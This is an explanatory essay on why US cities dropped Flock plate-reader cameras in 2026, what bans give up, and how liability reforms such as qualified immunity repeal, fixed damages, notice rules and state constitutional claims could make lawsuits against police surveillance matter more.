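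Nearly all of this happened in 2026, and most of it in a few months. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice counted 90 places that ended Flock contracts in August, about four times as many as in July.

The first wave came largely from fear of immigration enforcement. Flock's customers can search one another's cameras, so a town that bought cameras to find stolen cars could help federal agents. An Illinois audit in August 2025 found that Flock had broken state law by giving Customs and Border Protection access to plate data, according to the City of Berkeley (2026). The Chicago suburbs of Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts after the state investigated. Michigan Public (2026) describes similar campaigns in liberal college towns such as Flagstaff, Arizona, and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

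Misuse by officers broadened the opposition. In August 2026 authorities in Kentucky arrested an officer accused of using the cameras to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, and the police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over alleged abuse. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) reports that people had vandalised cameras in at least 36 states. Some of the damage and theft made the cameras harder to keep, whatever officials thought of them. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, declined to renew his contract after thieves took half of his cameras.

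Flock also lost customers through its own conduct. After Cambridge removed its 16 cameras, Flock technicians following an old work order that nobody had cancelled installed two more without telling the city. The City of Cambridge (2025) called this a material breach of trust and ended the contract. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* that cameras elsewhere stayed in service after customers cancelled, and that some police departments unplugged or removed the cameras themselves.

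By late summer Republican governors were also restricting plate readers. Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August. Florida barred plate readers from state highways three days later, and several sheriffs then dropped them everywhere. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reports that a Texas state agency had spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on its network. Plano disabled its cameras after the governor's order, and Hewitt cancelled because it had lost state funding. Outside money had made the cameras easier to keep, as grants had for face recognition software.

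### Did lawsuits play a part?

The Institute for Justice gives a reason for most cancellations on its list, and only one mentions a lawsuit. That one is in Cumberland, Rhode Island, where the town council voted six to one in October 2026 to end its contract after someone sued over a false arrest linked to the cameras. The institute has an incentive to credit litigation, because it represents the Norfolk residents and has a second federal suit against San Jose.

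The short reasons given on a list may leave out other influences. Several officials mentioned the Fourth Amendment, and the sheriff's office in Bland County, Virginia, cited "the ever changing legal constitutional questions". The Supreme Court had decided *Chatrie* in June, two months before cancellations surged in August. But Judge Sara Hill's ruling against the Tulsa deputy came on 1 October, after most of the cancellations, so it can't have caused them.

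The threat of a suit may be enough in a small town. The institute had written to Greers Ferry, Arkansas, demanding that it move a camera pointed at a family's home, and the town later removed its plate readers after residents raised concerns. Audits, press investigations and public records requests seem to have mattered more often. Bridgewater, Virginia, cancelled its plate readers after journalists revealed that police across the country had searched the town's data millions of times, and no driver had to show that anyone had looked up their own car.

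### Faster than a court, but easier to undo

The council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, cancelled its Flock contract the day after approving it. The Norfolk residents sued in 2024 and lost in January 2026, and their appeal is still pending. Even the slower political campaigns mostly took months, and they ended with the cameras off but without a ruling on whether their use was lawful.

The reach of these decisions is harder to judge. Flock says that more than 5,000 communities use its products, so even if all 284 places on the institute's list had been customers, fewer than 6 percent of its customers would have left. Volunteers have mapped more than 135,000 plate readers nationwide, and about four in five are Flock's.

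Flock also says that new city partnerships outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations that year when Flock made the claim, which would mean about 1,650 new partnerships. Flock was already claiming more than 5,000 police agencies in February, so that much growth should have noticeably raised the total by August. Flock may be counting renewals differently or including small deals, but it has not published the figures behind the ratio.

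A cancellation by one town also leaves its neighbours' cameras running. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments still have cameras inside the city limits. Each cancellation does make the shared network a little less valuable. Richmond's mayor gave this as a reason not to renew, saying the tool was "less useful" once other places had stopped using it. If enough large cities reason the same way, cancellations could speed up without any new scandal.

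A court ruling against Norfolk would bind federal courts in five states, and no council could overturn it by vote. Most cancellations leave the next council free to sign a new contract. Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew with Flock, but were still negotiating with the company in September. Denver dropped Flock but gave a plate reader contract to its competitor Axon, according to the security news site Breached.Company (2026). Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers altogether, while El Paso's council required its approval for any future cameras.

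The backlash may have had its widest effect on places that kept their cameras. In the summer of 2026 Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, which reduces what a search can find about a car by roughly three quarters. Agencies may be able to choose a longer period, but many organisations never change a default. No American judge has yet ordered a similar cut for plate readers.

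### What a ban gives up

Police want these tools because they sometimes solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. London's Metropolitan Police credit live face recognition with 962 arrests in a year, and a ban would have prevented or delayed some of them. When a ban prevents an arrest, it gives the people who would have benefited no way to complain, and they are as hard to identify as the drivers who lose a little privacy.

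The statistical evidence is more mixed than either side suggests. Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found larger falls in homicide and serious violence in cities whose police adopted face recognition. This is probably the best evidence against a ban. But police forces that buy face recognition often buy other technology and change their methods around the same time, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these changes from those of face recognition.

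Tokson points to research suggesting that plate readers can reduce car theft. But an early randomised trial in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, found no measurable drop in crime at hotspots that officers patrolled with plate readers, compared with similar places. The trial used a few readers on patrol cars, so it is weak evidence about networks of fixed cameras that detectives can search later. A later study by Koper and Lum found signs that one large department solved robberies and car thefts modestly more often after it expanded its use of plate readers.

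Flock claims its technology helps solve 10 percent of all reported crime in the United States. Police solve fewer than one in five of the violent and property crimes reported to them. If the claim covers the same crimes, Flock would be helping with more than half of those the police solve, even though most American police forces are not its customers. That is very hard to believe, although the cameras have clearly helped in many cases.

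A complete ban may also go further than protecting privacy requires. New Hampshire makes police delete license plate records within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle. Officers can still receive alerts about stolen cars and fugitives, but they can't look up where a driver went last month. They do lose the ability to trace a car that nobody was looking for when it was recorded, the use detectives value most after a shooting or kidnapping.

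Some officials have given up cameras knowing that they help solve crimes. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that when Tempe, Arizona, shut down its cameras in August 2026, the city said they had helped its police solve crimes but that the risk of misuse was too great. The city also said it would not look for another supplier. A serious crime that a camera might have solved would test that decision, much as rising homicides tested the ban in New Orleans.

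## Would different liability rules make lawsuits matter more?

Most cities that cancelled plate reader contracts in 2026 could sign new ones once the public loses interest. The threat of damages could last longer, but it is weak now because most people never learn that police searched for them, many who do can't find a lawyer, and payouts often have little effect on police departments. Reformers have proposed changes to address each of these problems.

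| Proposal | Problem it would fix | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal qualified immunity | Victims lose if no earlier case resembles theirs | State courts in Colorado, Montana, Nevada and New Mexico |
| Make the city or agency directly liable | Victims must trace the harm to a city policy | New Mexico |
| Make police pay from their own budget | Payouts come from someone else's money | Some police departments |
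| Pay winning plaintiffs' lawyers | Small claims don't cover a lawyer's time | Federal civil rights suits since 1976 |
| Fix damages per violation | Most people can't prove a loss | Illinois, for private companies |
| Require notice | People don't know that police searched for them | Wiretaps |
| Allow state privacy claims | Federal law may not treat the surveillance as a search | California and Montana |

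### Repealing qualified immunity

Only Congress or the Supreme Court can end qualified immunity nationwide, but states can let people sue in state court under state law and bar the defence there. The Institute for Justice lists the four states in the table as having done this for police. Connecticut went less far, and officers there keep their immunity if they had an "objectively good faith belief" that they were acting lawfully, according to Police1, a police news site.

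Schwartz expects repeal to clarify the law, because judges could no longer dismiss a case without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. This would matter most for new tools such as face recognition. She also predicts that people would file more suits and that each would take less time and money. But she thinks payouts would still have little influence on what police do, because cities would continue to pay on their officers' behalf and protect police budgets.

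The financial effect would probably be small. Courts dismissed only 3.9 percent of the cases in Schwartz's study on this ground. If all those plaintiffs had won, the chance of success in the earlier example would rise from 40 to about 44 percent. The department's expected bill would rise from $32,000 to about $35,000 a year, and adopting the $50,000 evidence rule still wouldn't save it money. If repeal also led twice as many victims to sue, the rule would save about $56,000, slightly more than it costs. The effect on people who now decide not to sue therefore matters more than the effect on cases already in court.

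### What happened in Colorado and New Mexico

Colorado removed the defence in June 2020 and New Mexico in July 2021. *Watching the Sky Not Fall*, by Reinert, Schwartz and James Pfander, compares them with Utah and Washington, which made no similar change. The researchers asked police agencies in all four states for records from before and after the reforms, according to the abstract posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette. They found no significant increase in lawsuits, payouts, insurance premiums or staff turnover, but they call the study preliminary. It covers 2017 to 2023, and only 55 percent of New Mexico agencies gave information on premiums and payouts, according to Bates's *New Mexico counties cite rising costs from Civil Rights Act* (2026).

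New Mexico's counties dispute the result. Their contributions to a shared insurance pool for police claims rose from $16.6 million in 2020 to $34.4 million in 2026. The number of claims stayed about the same, but each cost more. Bates reports in *Counties raise alarm over Civil Rights Act costs; lawyers defend it* that by August 2026 the pool had paid about $30 million in cases that included claims under the new law. One county paid $1.175 million after a police raid in which a 15-year-old boy died in a fire. Another paid $32,500 to a woman whom a sheriff's office had blocked from its Facebook page.

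The counties' figures for New Mexico are more complete, but there is no other state to compare them with. The cost of police claims nearly doubled in 2021, when the law was in force for only half the year, so something else probably raised costs too. A civil rights lawyer suggests that a rise in deaths at the Albuquerque jail contributed. Insurers were also raising premiums by 30 to 100 percent elsewhere, even for departments with few claims. The 63 percent increase that New Mexico's towns reported in 2022 is within that range.

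Both insurance figures come from Elliott Averett's *An Unqualified Defense of Qualified Immunity* (2023), the main paper on the other side. Averett, a former Seattle police officer, argues that Colorado's reform drove officers out and made those who stayed less active. Arrests in Colorado fell 36 percent in 2020, compared with 29 percent nationally. The state also lost 921 more law enforcement employees than it hired in 2020 and 2021, about 5 percent of the total. In a survey by Colorado police leaders, 65 percent of departing officers cited the new law as a factor.

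Averett admits he can't separate the law's effects from everything else that changed in 2020, including the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd. Hiring had also begun to fall relative to departures before the law. Colorado agencies hired 137 people for every 100 who left in 2018, 115 in 2019, 88 in 2020 and 73 in 2021. The drop before the law was larger than in its first full year. The four-state study is better evidence on staffing because it has a comparison group, though it may miss changes in agencies that didn't reply.

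Neither paper measures whether police violated people's rights less often. Stable payouts are good for taxpayers, but they give a police chief no new reason to be careful. Payouts could also have stayed stable because victims won more often while officers broke the law less, and the data can't show whether that happened. If Averett is right that officers held back, the law did change their behaviour, as lawsuits seem to have done in North Carolina, but he doesn't show whether the arrests they didn't make would have been lawful. A better test would count unlawful searches, or arrests based on a face match alone, before and after a reform.

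### Who gets sued and who pays

Colorado still lets people sue the officer. The employer normally pays, but an officer who did not act in good faith owes 5 percent of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less, according to Amsterdam News' *Invisible Shield* (2021). On a judgment the size of Robert Williams's $300,000 settlement, the officer would owe $15,000. That would worry most detectives, but Colorado's police union responded to the rule by adding cover to its legal defence plan and raising members' premiums.

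In New Mexico, people can sue only the public body, for up to about $2.5 million, and don't need to show that it had a bad policy. A law like this would make a large difference after a false face match. It would have let Alain Osorio, who was left with a claim against one Kentucky detective, sue the city. The Institute for Justice's *Americans Deserve Their Day in Court* gave New Mexico an A-minus, the highest grade of any state, and Colorado a C-plus.

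The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Health and Public Affairs Committee Substitute for Senate Bill 146* (2026) would have weakened the New Mexico law by lowering the cap, protecting public bodies that acted in good faith, and tying claims to "deliberate indifference". The bill failed, but its sponsor plans to try again.

Suing the city still doesn't take money from the police department. *New Federalism and Civil Rights Enforcement* (Reinert, Schwartz and Pfander, 2021) includes budgeting and indemnification among the things that states and cities could reform without waiting for Congress. But a sheriff who had to pay for lawsuits might cut training before surveillance software. New Mexico's counties already warn that higher insurance costs could reduce the training that prevents lawsuits.

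The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, suggests giving extra money to departments with sound policies and few misconduct incidents. Basing the bonus on policies seems safer, because a department can lower its incident count by not recording misconduct.

### Finding a lawyer

A plaintiff who wins a federal civil rights suit can usually make the defendant pay reasonable lawyers' fees, even if they far exceed the damages. Averett objects that winning defendants get nothing back unless the suit was frivolous, so cities settle weak cases to avoid the risk. He cites a case in which the jury gave only nominal damages and the court awarded $90,000 in fees and costs. A driver tracked by a plate reader may have no loss to prove, so such an award could be the only way to pay for a lawyer.

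Most people who sue still have no lawyer. Young (2026), in *Without a Lawyer*, counted 1,527 Section 1983 cases that Utah's federal court closed in ten years. In 73 percent of them, the plaintiff had no lawyer. According to court records, 1.1 percent of those cases settled, compared with 20.5 percent of cases with a lawyer. Lawyers pick the stronger cases, so having one does not explain the whole gap. About 27 percent of plaintiffs with lawyers either settled or won a judgment. That is well below the 40 percent in the worked example, though court records probably miss some settlements.

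Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Buckhannon* (2001), plaintiffs also can't recover legal fees if their suit only prompts the defendant to change its conduct voluntarily. Detroit's police chief announced new line-up rules days after Porcha Woodruff sued, but she lost the case, so the city owed her lawyers nothing. A state could require defendants to pay fees whenever a suit causes a change of policy. More lawyers might then take such cases, although a city that expected to owe fees would have less reason to give in early.

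### What fixed damages did in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprints or face template. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019 the state's highest court held that claimants don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Lawyers can therefore combine many small claims into one large lawsuit.

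Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. Roughly 1.6 million people claimed a share and received several hundred dollars each. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the deal, Facebook shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause. It later brought back face recognition for narrower purposes, such as detecting scam ads.

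Few cases against governments have come close to this. The law doesn't apply to state and local agencies or to contractors working for them. The legislature had good reason to be cautious with public money. If each of the 200,000 drivers in the earlier plate reader example could claim $1,000, the city would owe $200 million for an intrusion that the drivers together valued at $2 million. Illinois ran into a similar problem with companies after its highest court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its workers' fingers, and in 2024 legislators limited the law to one award per person.

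A smaller fixed sum would be more proportionate. At $10 a driver, a class action would cost the city $2 million, compared with $200 if 20 people sued separately. New York City already sets a minimum award of $1,000 when people win certain civil rights claims against its police. But that minimum helps only if a court finds that the police broke the law, and most judges have so far declined to find that police did so by using plate readers.

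### Suing the supplier

A company can't claim qualified immunity, and it pays damages from its own money. The lawsuits against Clearview AI, a face search company, are the best test of whether suing suppliers also limits the police.

The ACLU and several community groups sued the company under the Illinois law, and a court signed a consent order on 11 May 2022. According to the ACLU, the order's two main terms permanently bar Clearview from selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and bar it for five years from selling access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police. TechHQ's *Clearview AI* quotes the ACLU's explanation that Clearview can't use the exception for government contractors in Illinois during those five years. As in Williams's case, the plaintiffs won terms in a settlement that a judge might not have ordered.

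The Clearview AI lawsuit is one of the few to have stopped police from using a surveillance product, but the ban on Illinois police ends in May 2027. It doesn't cover federal agents or police in other states. Illinois police could still search mugshots or use another company's software. Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* quotes an EFF lawyer who wanted more states to copy the Illinois law and add a ban on government use.

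People whose faces were in Clearview's database also brought a class action. The company couldn't afford a large payment, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23 percent stake in the company's value. Because police are its main customers, class members will receive more if police buy more face searches. A plaintiff who wants less surveillance should probably refuse a deal like this.

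### Telling people that police looked them up

Damages can't deter a search that nobody discovers. Washington State requires agencies to tell criminal defendants before trial if they used face recognition on them, but this doesn't help people who are never charged. A broader rule could copy the one for wiretaps, which requires notice within 90 days unless a judge allows a longer delay.

Plate searches would be the easiest place to start giving notice, because police can find the car's registered owner. In the earlier example, a department ran 20,000 searches a year and 200 led to charges. Notice would reach many of the owners whose plates were searched in the other 19,800 cases, and if one in 1,000 sued, the department would face about 20 suits a year. Notice could also expose misuse without a lawsuit. The Kentucky officer accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times would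 probably have stopped much sooner if she had received a letter after the first search.

Notifying people about face searches is harder because the software may return dozens of lookalikes, few of whom would want to be told they resemble a suspect. Police could notify only the people they investigated further. With live scanning, police would have to identify everyone who walked past to notify them, which is more intrusive than the scan itself.

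### State constitutions

State courts can interpret their own constitutions as more protective than the Fourth Amendment, and federal standing rules don't bind them. *Enforcing State Constitutions Through Constitutional Torts*, a 2026 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists 11 states with an express constitutional right to privacy and eight with their own version of Section 1983. Only California is on both lists, but a judge there dismissed the San Jose plate reader case.

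Montana may be a better place to sue. It has an express privacy right, its courts have allowed damages claims directly under the state constitution, and it has banned the immunity defence for police in state court. The chapter argues that other state courts should also allow such claims where victims have no adequate remedy, and notes that 35 state constitutions expressly promise a remedy for legal injuries. Courts can reverse themselves, though, as Iowa's highest court did when it ended these claims in 2023 after allowing them in 2017.

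State law might also help people like Jesus Gutierrez, whom federal agents scanned in Chicago. Several states now let people sue federal agents, though Trump administration officials say the agents have "total immunity" (McEvers, 2026, *Some states are allowing lawsuits against federal agents*). California's legislature passed a bill, *SB747* (California Legislature, 2026), that would let people sue anyone who violates their federal constitutional rights while acting with government authority. Protect Democracy, which co-sponsored the bill, says it would close the gap left by the end of *Bivens* claims. Defendants could still move these cases to federal court. A similar Colorado bill, *SB26-176 State Remedies for Constitutional Rights Violation* (ACLU of Colorado, 2026), stalled in May 2026, and the federal government is already fighting the Illinois laws.

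### The case against larger awards

Averett mainly worries that liability would make police too cautious. People can sue an officer for a bad arrest but rarely for failing to prevent a crime, so doing nothing is safer for the officer. A detective who never runs the face search that would have found a murderer is likewise unlikely to be sued.

The risk of over-deterrence depends on what triggers the damages. If police pay only for arresting someone on a weak match, detectives can avoid liability by finding more evidence first, and can still use the software. If police pay for every car they photograph, a city might also have to give up alerts for stolen cars and missing people. Over-deterrence is therefore a much stronger objection to large fixed awards for plate readers than to making it easier to sue for wrongful arrest.

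A second objection is that taxpayers bear the cost. *Defending Qualified Immunity* argues that cities will probably pay by cutting services that poor people depend on. This is a good reason to cap awards or take them from the police budget, but victims who get no compensation bear the whole loss themselves, and some of them are poor too.

Larger awards might also become a routine expense. Averett predicts that settlements will become "the cost of doing business" for police departments, and fixed sums are the easiest to budget for. Detroit paid Williams more than it had agreed to pay for the 2020 extension of its software contract, but it kept the software. Its detectives still have to follow the line-up rules in his settlement, because the city can't pay to ignore a court order.
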